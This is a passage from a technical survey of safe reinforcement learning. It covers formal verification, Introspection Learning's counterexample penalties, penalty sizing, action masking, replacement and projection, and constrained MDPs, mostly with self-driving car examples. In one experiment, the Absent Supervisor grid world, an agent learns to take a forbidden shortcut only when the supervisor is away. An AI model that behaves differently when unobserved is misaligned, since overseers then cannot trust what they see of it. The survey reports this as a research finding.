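Once the classifier exists, RNN-ProVe takes less than a tenth of a second. On the smallest grid, leaving out the classifier makes the violation rate look almost 17 times as high, because the policy is then tested on histories that cannot happen. The 13 per cent violation rate on the middle grid is a real weakness, concentrated in certain cells near obstacles, and the policies' high average return during training did not reveal it.

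For the largest grid, the reported violation rate is 0.79 per cent with a margin of error of 2.61 percentage points, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from zero to 3.4 per cent. The margins should also be treated with caution, because the paper's theorem concerns violations as a share of all hidden states, while the reported rates are shares of the feasible ones. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to very rare violations, since halving the margin requires about four times as many samples.

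### States the policy never reaches

A solver may return counterexamples that the policy never reaches. The steering policy, for example, breaks the rule at an offset of 0.5 m, but the car may never drift that far.

To find out whether a policy can reach a counterexample, the checker also needs a model of how the state changes. It can start from a set of initial states, compute bounds on the states after one step, and repeat. According to the survey, these bounds become looser as the number of steps grows. Suppose the true offset never exceeds 0.1 m, but each step adds 0.02 m of slack to the bound. After ten steps the bound is 0.3 m, above 0.285 m, so the checker can no longer prove that the car obeys the rule. A designer can sometimes avoid this by proving that a car within 0.25 m of the centre is still within 0.25 m after any single step. The interval proof then covers every state that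 such a car can reach.

Violation rates have a related problem, because they weight every state in the region equally. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues interpret the rate as the probability of a violation, which is correct if states are drawn uniformly from the region, but a moving car does not visit states uniformly. If the car's offset is normally distributed around the centre with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the steering policy breaks the rule in 0.4 per cent of its decisions, even though it breaks the rule over 43 per cent of the range. At ten decisions per second, this is still one violation every 23 seconds on average.

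The violation rate also depends on the region the designer chooses. The same policy violates the rule in 5 per cent of offsets up to 0.3 m, 43 per cent of those up to 0.5 m and 71.5 per cent of those up to 1 m. Rates for different policies are therefore comparable only over the same region. Even then, a policy with a lower rate can break the rule more often on the road if its counterexamples lie in states it enters on every journey.

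## Penalising forbidden pairs during training

A checker that finds counterexamples can also supply training data. In a method called Introspection Learning, Serrano and Warren query the policy during training and add each counterexample to its training data with a large negative reward. A car trained this way can learn to avoid a forbidden turn without ever making it, even in simulation.

### The Introspection Learning algorithm

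The method extends an off-policy learning algorithm, which is one that can learn from experience produced by a different policy. Serrano and Warren used Double DQN, in which a neural network estimates the action value Q of each action in a given state. The agent stores its experiences in a replay buffer. Each experience consists of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. Training draws batches of 64 stored experiences and moves the estimate of Q(s, a) towards, roughly,

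r + γ max Q(s′, a′).

If the episode ended with that action, the experience is called terminal and the target is just r.

The designer chooses the sets of state-action pairs to search, a schedule of episodes after which to search them, and a reward cutoff. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Train for one episode in the ordinary way.
2. If a search is due and the recent average reward is below the cutoff, ask the solver for a counterexample in each set.
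3. Store each counterexample s with the chosen action π(s) as a terminal experience with a large negative reward, such as −100.

Suppose the solver finds that the policy would steer a car by 2° at 25 m/s on a clear straight road. The new experience pulls the Q-value of this pair towards −100. A neural network generalises, so the values of similar turns in similar states fall too. Once another angle has a higher value, the policy switches to it. The solver then searches again for states where the policy still chooses a forbidden angle.

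The stored experience is partly invented, since nobody has run the simulator to see where the 2° turn leads. Serrano and Warren note that running the simulator from the counterexample and storing the true reward and next state would distort the learning problem less. They kept the invented version because gathering experience is risky or expensive in the applications they had in mind.

Counterexamples that the policy never reaches, or that closely resemble one another, may bias the training data. Serrano and Warren considered balancing the examples before storing them, but found this unnecessary with suitable query sets and a reasonable schedule.

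### A penalty that preserves the optimal policies

Adding a penalty can change which policies are optimal, but Serrano and Warren prove that a particular penalty does not if every policy optimal for the original reward is already good. They call this assumption Strong Compatibility, or compatibility for short. Here, "optimal" means optimal from every state.

Their modified problem changes only the pairs in the forbidden set B. Each of these pairs now ends the episode, with the reward

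r†(s, a) = −1 + min Q^π(s, a),

where the minimum runs over all policies π and Q^π is the action value in the original problem. The new reward is therefore 1 less than the worst expected return that could have followed the forbidden action. Under compatibility, the original and modified problems have exactly the same optimal policies.

The proof has four steps:

1. A good policy never uses a forbidden pair, so it has the same return in both problems.
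2. Let π be optimal in the original problem. By compatibility, π is good, so its return does not change. Switching to another allowed action cannot improve on it, because such an action has the same value as before. Switching to a forbidden action cannot improve on it either, because the value of that action is now at least 1 lower than it was. So π is also optimal in the modified problem.
3. Suppose a policy chooses a forbidden action in some state s. In the modified problem, its return from s is at least 1 below the original optimum. By step 2, other policies still reach that optimum, so this policy is not optimal. All optimal policies of the modified problem are therefore good.
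4. By step 1, these policies have the same return in both problems. By step 2, that return equals the original optimum. They are therefore optimal in the original problem too.

In the toy car example, suppose the designer forbids only the sharp turn on a clear road. All three optimal policies keep straight there, so compatibility holds. The worst expected return after a sharp turn is 0, so the new reward is −1. Keeping straight is still worth 25, while the value of the sharp turn drops from 10 to −1.

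The optimal policies were already good, so the benefit of the penalty must come during learning. A learner with rough estimates of Q is less likely to confuse 25 with −1 than with 10, so if training stops before the policy is optimal, it may make fewer forbidden choices.

Compatibility can fail for trivial reasons. If the designer also forbids sharp turns in the wreck, where all actions are worth 0, one of the three optimal policies becomes bad. The modified problem then has only two optimal policies, both still optimal for the original reward.

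The theorem also does not describe the algorithm exactly. Calculating the lowest Q requires finding the worst policy for each forbidden pair, so the experiments use −100 instead. The algorithm penalises only the counterexamples that the solver finds, so the buffer may still hold forbidden actions from ordinary episodes with their real rewards and next states. If the ordinary target for a pair is 150 and the buffer contains as many ordinary experiences of it as invented ones, the network would learn a value of about 25, midway between 150 and −100.

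### When the reward favours a forbidden action

A one-state problem shows what can happen without compatibility. A car is always in the same state, γ is 0.9, and it can go straight for a reward of 1 or make a forbidden swerve. Both actions lead back to the same state. The table compares a swerve that pays 0 with one that pays 3:

| | Swerve pays 0 | Swerve pays 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Return from always going straight | 10 | 10 |
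| Return from always swerving | 0 | 30 |
| Lowest Q of a swerve | 0 | 12 |
| New terminal reward for a swerve | −1 | 11 |
| Optimal action after the change | straight | swerve |

When the swerve has a reward of 0, compatibility holds and going straight remains optimal. When it has a reward of 3, the original optimal policy is to swerve every time. The worst policy after a swerve goes straight for ever, so the lowest Q is 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12. Subtracting 1 gives a terminal reward of 11, which is still more than the 10 for going straight, so the agent still has an incentive to swerve even though doing so ends the episode.

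A fixed terminal reward of −100 makes going straight optimal. This restores the good policy but changes the optimum, because the best policy for the original reward always swerves. The designer wants this change if they added the rule to correct a faulty reward.

A penalty of this size is much larger than necessary. Let V_U(s) be the highest return that any good policy achieves from state s. If every forbidden pair ends the episode with a reward below V_U(s), the optimal policies of the modified problem are exactly the best good policies, because a forbidden action is worse than following the best good policy, whose return has not changed. This holds with or without compatibility. In the one-state example, V_U is 10, so even a terminal reward of 9.9 makes the car go straight. The car receives no further rewards once the episode ends.

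The formula in the theorem can therefore work even if compatibility fails. In the earlier example, a sharp turn on a clear road gives the toy car a reward of 20. The lowest Q of that turn is also 20, so its new terminal reward is 19. The best good policy has a return of 25, so keeping straight becomes optimal.

### How large the penalty must be

A designer usually does not know V_U, but can use a lower bound on it. If no allowed step has a reward below r_min, no good policy can have a return below r_min / (1 − γ). If episodes can end, r_min must also be at most 0, because every step after the end has a reward of 0. Any terminal reward below this bound is low enough. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of −1 per step, the bound is −100.

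If the designer penalises only the eventual harm, and not the action that made it unavoidable, discounting weakens the penalty. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculate how large it must then be. In their model, transitions are deterministic, and harm follows at most H steps after an action that makes it unavoidable. From then on, the agent receives −C at every step for ever. Every optimal action is safe if

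C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max,

where r_max is the highest possible reward. To prove this, they compare the best unsafe case with the worst safe one. An unsafe action can earn at most r_max for H steps before the penalties start. A safe action allows the agent to stay safe for ever and earn at least r_min at each step. The condition makes even the worst safe case better.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the total penalty C / (1 − γ) must exceed about 11 if harm comes within 10 steps, 173 if it can take 100 steps, and 15,000 if it can take 500. If the forbidden pair itself is penalised, H = 0 and any total penalty above 0 is enough. A designer who has already worked out which actions lead to unsafe states can therefore use much smaller penalties than one who penalises only crashes.

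*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the danger of too small a penalty. An agent receives a penalty of 1 per step, without discounting. The goal is two steps away and an unsafe state is one step away, and both end the episode. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is no larger than for an ordinary step, the optimal policy goes straight there, because the total penalty is at most 1, compared with 2 for reaching the goal. A penalty above 2 for entering the unsafe state makes the goal the better choice.

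For tasks of this kind, they propose the penalty (r_max − r_min) D / C, where D is the longest expected time any policy takes to end an episode and C measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. They present this as the exact threshold, but it can be too high. Suppose the first move in their example goes the wrong way with probability 0.4, and each attempt to step into the goal fails with the same probability. Then D is 2 and C is 0.2, so the formula gives 10, although any penalty above about 2.7 is enough.

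Since D and C are hard to measure, Nangue Tasse and colleagues estimate the penalty during training from the gap between the lowest and highest values the agent has learned. They also tested fixed penalties of up to 5 in a grid world with lava. Small penalties led to more failures, and large ones slowed learning. According to *CSPO* (2026), large penalties in deep reinforcement learning can also make gradients noisier and policies overly cautious.

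Ending the episode after a forbidden action can encourage that action if ordinary steps have negative rewards. Suppose a car receives a reward of −1 per step, its destination is 50 steps away and γ is 0.99. Driving there has a return of about −39.5. If a forbidden swerve ends the episode with a reward of −20, the optimal policy swerves immediately. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes a similar problem in a method that reduces future rewards whenever a robot violates a constraint. The reduction also shrinks future penalties, so a violation can increase the return. The paper's remedy is to use only positive rewards, so that losing future rewards always lowers the return.

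Some learning algorithms also reward randomness, or entropy, to encourage exploration. Their optimal policy chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(q/α), where q is a version of the action value that includes the entropy bonus and α sets the strength of the bonus. With two actions and α = 1, a forbidden action whose q is 5 lower than the other's still has a probability of about 0.7 per cent. A larger penalty reduces this probability. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) proves that such penalties can approximate an absolute ban as closely as the designer likes, but that no finite penalty reproduces it exactly. It also proves that, above some finite penalty, the most probable actions are the same as under the ban. The designer can therefore train the stochastic policy with a penalty above that level, then deploy the deterministic policy that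 always takes the most probable action.

### The experiments of 2019

Serrano and Warren tested their method on a simulated moon landing and two grid worlds. All three used small networks.

In the moon landing task, every 100 episodes until the average reward reached a threshold, the solver searched for choices that would take the craft further from the landing zone. Each counterexample received a reward of −100, the same as a crash. Over 20 random seeds, agents trained this way solved the task in a mean of 893 episodes. Agents trained by Double DQN alone failed, on average, to solve it within 500,000 time steps.

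The solver also checked the agents at four points during training. The table gives the percentage of queries with each result, first for a selection of the sets searched during training and then for a different selection:

| Query sets | Training | No violation, proved | Counterexample | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from training | ordinary | 6.3 | 68.1 | 25.6 |
| from training | Introspection Learning | 24.0 | 42.1 | 34.0 |
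| different selection | ordinary | 83.3 | 1.4 | 15.3 |
| different selection | Introspection Learning | 85.3 | 0.6 | 14.2 |

On the sets from training, the share of queries with a proof almost quadrupled, but 42 per cent still produced a counterexample. The share with a proof rose for 11 of the 20 seeds, stayed the same for seven and fell for two. No agent had a proof for every query. On the different selection, ordinary training already did well, which left little room for improvement.

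Serrano and Warren think the schedule probably explains why these agents had fewer proofs by the end of training. Once the average reward passes the threshold, the solver stops supplying counterexamples, so later training can undo their effect. A designer who wants a compliant final policy would need to keep searching for counterexamples until training ends and check the result.

The faster learning is hard to attribute to safety because the rule is so close to the simulator's own reward. The solver's examples mostly repeat the existing penalty with a much larger value. The rule may also forbid some good choices. For example, a craft drifting quickly towards the pad may need to fire an engine in the opposite direction to slow down. If the query sets include such states, compatibility probably fails.

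In the second test, Cliff Walk, an agent crosses a grid to a goal. It receives a reward of −1 per step, or −100 for stepping off a cliff, which ends the episode. The forbidden pairs are the steps off the cliff. This test is cleaner than the first because the environment already treats these pairs exactly as Introspection Learning does, so the method doesn't change the optimum. It only adds examples that the agent might otherwise collect slowly.

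Introspection Learning made the policies much safer during training but only slightly faster to train. At every time step, the researchers counted the states from which the current policy would step off the cliff, rather than actual falls. Over a whole training run, this count averaged 112 with the method and 29,501 without it, across five seeds. The number of episodes needed to solve the task fell only from 229 to 208.

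In the third test, Absent Supervisor, the method changed the final policy. The reward is 50 for reaching the goal, −1 for each step, and a further −30 for taking a short cut if a supervisor is present. Without Introspection Learning, the agent learned to take the short cut when the supervisor was away. With a terminal reward of −100 for entering the short cut, it learned to go the long way round.

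Compatibility fails here because the best policy for the original reward takes the short cut when nobody is watching. The theorem's formula would still have worked. After entering the short cut, the worst policy wanders for ever with a reward of −1 per step, which gives a return of −100 if γ is 0.99. The formula therefore gives −101, far below the return from going the long way round.

Only the moon landing tested the solver, because the grid worlds did not need it. Serrano and Warren also chose each rule for an environment where they knew what good behaviour looked like. The results show that penalising counterexamples can change what a small network learns, but they do not show how well the method works with large networks or with rules whose consequences the designer has not foreseen.

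### Repeating the search until no counterexample remains

*Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) describes a general repair loop. A checker finds counterexamples, training removes them, and the checker searches again. If the checker never misses a counterexample and the loop ends, the final policy is safe. But the loop may never end, because each repair can create new counterexamples.

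To prevent old faults from returning, the loop keeps all earlier counterexamples and tests the policy on them after each repair. Boetius and Leue also train a safety critic, a second network that predicts whether a run from a given state will become unsafe, because simulating every run during repair would take a lot of computation. If the critic stops predicting that an old counterexample is unsafe, the policy may return to its original behaviour, and the two networks can end up repeating the same changes. Boetius and Leue propose keeping the old unsafe runs in the critic's training data too to avoid this, but they report no experiments.

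Exact checking is often too slow to run at every training step, so Marzari and colleagues replaced it with sampling in their 2023 work on collecting safety properties online. When a simulated robot collides with something, their method, CROP, draws a small box around the preceding state and forbids, throughout that box, the action that caused the collision. It merges similar boxes, samples 10,000 states from each, and penalises the reward by the share of states in which the policy would choose the forbidden action. In navigation tasks, CROP achieved higher returns and fewer violations than earlier methods, including one with hand-written rules. However, it can create a rule only after the robot has collided.

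A designer can change where training episodes start instead of changing the reward. In *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, Marzari, Liu and colleagues (2024) start some episodes in small regions around states that led to earlier violations. The share of such episodes, ε, falls as training continues. They find the violations during ordinary training and use a verifier only afterwards, to measure the results.

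*VESPA* (König, Marton et al., 2026) uses a verifier to choose the starting states. Its policies are decision trees, which compare one state variable at a time with a threshold. Each tree divides the states into boxes with one action per box, which makes verification easier. The verifier calculates which states the policy can reach after each step and checks them against the requirement.

If the check fails, VESPA works backwards from the violation and starts half of the new training episodes in the earlier states. Starting at the violation itself would be too late to prevent it. With a rule about state-action pairs, a counterexample is the state just before the forbidden choice, so training can start in that state if it has an allowed action.

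The first task, CartPole, is to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart. König and colleagues started with 24 trained policies and ran each with two random seeds. To isolate the effect of the counterexamples, they compared VESPA with the same loop using only ordinary starting states. On average, the verifier could at first prove that a policy was safe for 63.8 steps:

| | VESPA | Ordinary starting states |
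|---|---|---|
| Safe steps proved after training, at least | 92.7 | 85.2 |
| Average return (496 at the start) | 423 | 477 |

VESPA proved about as many safe steps after two rounds as the comparison did after ten. But training from ordinary starting states produced roughly three-quarters of the final gain, so much of the improvement came from further training and from accepting only policies that passed at least as deep a check. The figures are lower bounds because the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 VESPA runs and 26 of the 48 comparison runs. No policy reached the target of 200 proved steps.

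The loss of return may be a side effect of the set-up. König and colleagues think a likely cause is that training episodes ended at step 200, while return was measured over 500 steps.

In the second task, MountainCarContinuous, a car must climb out of a valley within 200 steps by swinging back and forth. None of the 12 original policies could be proved to succeed from every starting position. After at most five rounds of training, 53 of 60 runs with VESPA had a complete proof, compared with 46 of 60 with ordinary starting states. The average return rose from 84 to 92 with both methods, so obtaining the proofs did not reduce performance on this task.

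The verifier's bounds can produce false failures, but this was rare in MountainCarContinuous, where 98.6 per cent of the starting regions without a proof contained a real failure. A proof holds only for the known model of the environment and the chosen number of steps.

König and colleagues also show that a policy with a high return can still commit violations. They checked six CartPole policies with almost perfect returns and could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. One of the six failed from only 12 of 100 million randomly chosen starting states. Ordinary training would almost never start from one of those 12 states, but a verifier can find the region that contains them.

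How a program finds counterexamples can determine whether training succeeds. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) trains a different kind of network, which serves as a safety certificate, on states that violate the certificate's conditions. For a robot arm, systematically enumerating such states led to a verified certificate after about 2,129 rounds of training, while sampling states uniformly did not produce one within 5,000 rounds.

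## Blocking forbidden actions or limiting how often they occur

Penalties during training make forbidden actions rarer but do not rule them out. A designer can rule them out by adding a safeguard, a program that stops every forbidden action before the car carries it out. A milder method allows forbidden actions but limits how often the car takes them on average.

### Masking, replacement and projection

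*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of safeguard. Masking lets the policy choose only among the allowed actions. Replacement lets the policy choose any action, then swaps a forbidden choice for an allowed one. Projection changes a forbidden choice to the nearest allowed action.

Suppose a car is driving at 25 m/s on a clear straight road, where the rule against sharp turns limits steering to 0.51° on either side. If its network chooses 2° to the left, projection changes this to 0.51° to the left. Replacement can use either a fallback controller, which might steer straight ahead, or an allowed angle drawn at random. A random angle is as likely to point right as left, so the car may steer right even though the network chose left.

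Masking is simplest when the policy picks from a short list of angles. Suppose the network gives 2° a probability of 0.6, 0.5° a probability of 0.3 and 0° a probability of 0.1. The mask removes 2° and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.4. The car then steers 0.5° with probability 0.75 and 0° with probability 0.25.

For continuous angles, Krasowski and colleagues shrink the full range of actions to fit the allowed range. If the wheels can turn up to 30° either way, every output is multiplied by 0.51/30 = 0.017, so 2° becomes 0.034°. Angles that were already allowed also change, so 0.5° becomes 0.0085°. The network's output is a share of the allowed range, so the same output produces a larger angle at lower speeds. The formula requires both ranges to be boxes with the same centre. If the car were allowed to steer left but not right, the largest allowed range centred on 0° would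 contain only 0°.

A safeguard also affects which actions the car tries during training. Suppose an untrained policy draws angles evenly between −2° and 2°, so that about a quarter of them are allowed. Projection moves the rest to the nearest limit, so the car steers at exactly 0.51° left or right in almost three-quarters of its steps. Random replacement instead spreads the replaced angles evenly over the allowed range.

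The methods need different amounts of computation. To mask a list of actions, the safeguard must check every action on it, but with a fallback controller it checks only the action the policy chose. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise describes replacement and projection as often more efficient than masking, because they need to find only one safe action.

A program can compute the mask from a model of the environment, if one is available. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this in two grid worlds, one with lava beside slippery ground and one with an adversary that tries to catch the agent. The program calculates the risk of every state-action pair and gives the agent a mask at each training step. The designer can vary the risk threshold, as in Bouton and colleagues' method.

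### When no action is allowed

None of these methods works in a state where U(s) is empty, because masking would divide by zero and there is no allowed action to draw or project onto. Krasowski and colleagues therefore require the system to start in a state with a verified action, and they count an action as verified only if every state it can lead to also has one. The system then always has a verified action available. Allowed sets computed by removing unsafe states from a model meet this condition, but a handwritten rule may not.

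If another driver does something the model excludes, the car may still end up in a state with no verified action. Projection can fail even when an allowed action exists, because small numerical errors can prevent the solver from finding a solution. Krasowski and colleagues encountered this problem in their experiments.

Some projection methods plan several steps ahead and keep the last plan as a backup. Each plan ends in a set of states where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For a car, this could be a standstill at the roadside. If the solver finds no new plan at the next step, the car follows the rest of the old plan until it reaches that set or the solver finds a new one. Other systems switch to a fallback controller when the solver fails. But if every action really is forbidden, the fallback controller also breaks the rule and can only limit the damage.

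### Good behaviour from a bad network

The network and the safeguard together assign an action to every state, so the combination is a policy. It is a good policy if no U(s) is empty, even if the network alone is a bad one.

The toy car shows how this can happen. Suppose the only forbidden pair is a sharp turn on a clear road, and the safeguard replaces it with keeping straight or braking, each with probability 0.5. This raises the value of choosing the sharp turn from 10 to 22.5, the average of 25 for keeping straight and 20 for braking, so the network learns a higher value for the forbidden turn than for braking. If the safeguard always replaces the turn with keeping straight, choosing the turn is worth 25, and the network can choose it on every clear road without losing any return. If someone then removes the safeguard, the car makes those turns, and half of them wreck it.

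Projection has a similar effect. Choices of 2° and 5° both become 0.51°, so they lead to the same rewards, and those rewards don't train the network to choose the smaller angle. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this "action aliasing" in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* and compare two ways to build projection into training.

One way to train a policy with the projection is to treat the projection as part of the environment. The learning algorithm stays the same, but it has to learn the projection's effect from experience. The other way is to make the projection the last layer of the policy network, so that the algorithm can calculate how a change in the chosen angle affects the executed one. When the chosen angle is around 2°, a small change has no effect, because 1.9° and 2.1° are both projected to 0.51°, so the calculation gives the network no signal to reduce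 its angle.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the highest achievable return is the same whether the projection is part of the policy or part of the environment. In their experiments, aliasing, where several unsafe actions are projected to the same safe action, did more harm when the projection was part of the policy. With suitable remedies, however, this version could match or outperform the other.

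A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the square of the correction. With a weight of 1, the penalty is (2 − 0.51)², or about 2.2, for choosing 2° and about 20 for choosing 5°. Training then favors network choices closer to the allowed range.

Masking prevents the car from ever carrying out a masked action, so the network has no data on its results and may greatly overestimate its value. The mask therefore has to stay in place after training.

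Adding a safeguard only after training can also cause problems. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a policy trained without one may come to rely on unsafe actions. Once the safeguard blocks those actions, the policy may perform poorly or fail because it has not learned a safe alternative.

### Comparing the three methods

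Krasowski and colleagues compared all three methods on two simulated tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms, with ten random seeds for each configuration. All the safeguards used the same set of safe states, computed in advance.

The agents with safeguards never violated the safety limits, but the agents without safeguards did, even after training had converged. On the quadrotor, random replacement earned the highest average reward of the three methods. Penalizing each intervention improved both replacement and projection, raising their rewards above the average for the agents without safeguards.

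Projection may have done worse because it moves actions to the edge of the allowed set, which often leaves few allowed actions at the next step. Masking worked well on the pendulum but had mixed results on the quadrotor, where requiring centred boxes may have excluded many safe actions. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about better forms of masking or larger tasks.

In 2025, *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* still cited this benchmark for the claim that replacement performs best. Walter and colleagues have since tested projection and a form of masking that handles more shapes than boxes, using simulators that directly calculate how the reward depends on each action. They report that training with safeguards performed as well as or better than training without them on three control tasks.

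### A budget for violations

Safeguards need a way to check actions in advance. If no suitable model exists, or if occasional violations are tolerable, the designer can use a constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost to each state-action pair and sets a budget κ for the expected discounted cost. To apply it to a forbidden set, let c(s, a) be 1 for a forbidden pair and 0 for an allowed one. The aim is then to find the policy with the highest expected return that satisfies

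E[c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + …] ≤ κ.

A policy that makes a forbidden choice at every step has a cost of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. If it makes a forbidden choice in a fraction p of its steps, the cost is 100p. A budget of 1 therefore permits violations in 1 per cent of steps, which is 360 per hour at ten decisions per second. To permit only one per hour, the budget would have to be about 0.003.

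The budget limits a discounted average, so it also allows policies whose violations are very unevenly spread. With the same budget of 1, a policy may obey the rule for the first 46 seconds and then break it at every step for ever, because the discounted total of those later violations is just under 1. A policy may also obey the rule throughout 99 per cent of journeys and break it at every step on the rest.

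If forbidden actions earn more reward than allowed ones, the best policy takes them as often as the budget permits. In the earlier problem with a single state, going straight has a reward of 1, a forbidden swerve has a reward of 3, and γ is 0.9. A budget of 1 allows the car to swerve in 10 per cent of its steps, which raises its return from 10 to 12. Further training will not remove these swerves because they are part of the optimal policy.

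With a budget of 0, a policy keeps its expected cost within the limit only if it has no chance of ever taking a forbidden action. This bans forbidden actions completely, but only in states the policy can reach from its starting states, so it matches the weaker definition that judges a policy on those states alone.

Learning algorithms often handle the budget with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a penalty that they adjust during training. They maximise

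return − λ (cost − κ)

and raise λ while the cost exceeds the budget. When the cost falls below the budget, λ falls again, though never below 0. With a budget of 0, the cost can never be below the budget, so λ can only rise or stay the same.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) object in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that such methods provide safety only once training has converged, so the constraint does not protect the car while it is still learning. They add a second constraint, which requires the next few states of each trajectory to stay within limits on quantities such as speed and time to collision. A learned network estimates whether a trajectory meets this constraint, and a second multiplier penalises violations. This warns the car about individual states, but a learned estimate and a finite penalty do not block the action.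 Krasowski also notes that methods with cost constraints achieve safety only in expectation and give no guarantee in unfamiliar states.

### Cost constraints in recorded traffic

Besides their tests with sensor noise, Keswani and Bhattacharyya compared five algorithms for cost constraints under normal conditions. They trained each on 5,000 scenarios from the Waymo dataset and tested it on 1,000 others, with and without a prediction of how soon the next violation would occur. The cost again counts only collisions and leaving the road, not every choice that leads to them. In each cell, the figure without the prediction comes first:

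| Algorithm | Average cost per scenario | Reached destination | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 / 1.52 | 88% / 82% | 16% / 21% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 / 1.54 | 81% / 90% | 20% / 14% |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 / 1.22 | 67% / 92% | 36% / 12% |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 / 1.60 | 82% / 83% | 22% / 21% |
| P3O | 1.96 / 1.25 | 89% / 93% | 12% / 9% |

The average cost fell for four of the five algorithms, but even the best policy left the road in 9 per cent of scenarios. The recorded human drives had an average cost of 0.16 when replayed in the simulator.

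A policy with a low average cost can also commit frequent violations. Without the prediction, TRPO-PID had the lowest cost but left the road in more than a third of scenarios, more often than any other algorithm. CPO had a higher cost but left the road less than half as often. A car can also reach its destination without driving safely. For CPO without the prediction, the shares for reaching the destination and leaving the road add up to 104 per cent, so the car must have done both in at least 4 per cent of scenarios.

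The benefit of the prediction also depended on the dataset. In a separate test with policies trained on nuPlan, the prediction raised TRPO-PID's average cost from 2.49 to 5.17. It lowered PPO-Lagrangian's from 1.57 to 1.15, but the car reached its destination in 66 per cent of scenarios, down from 72 per cent.
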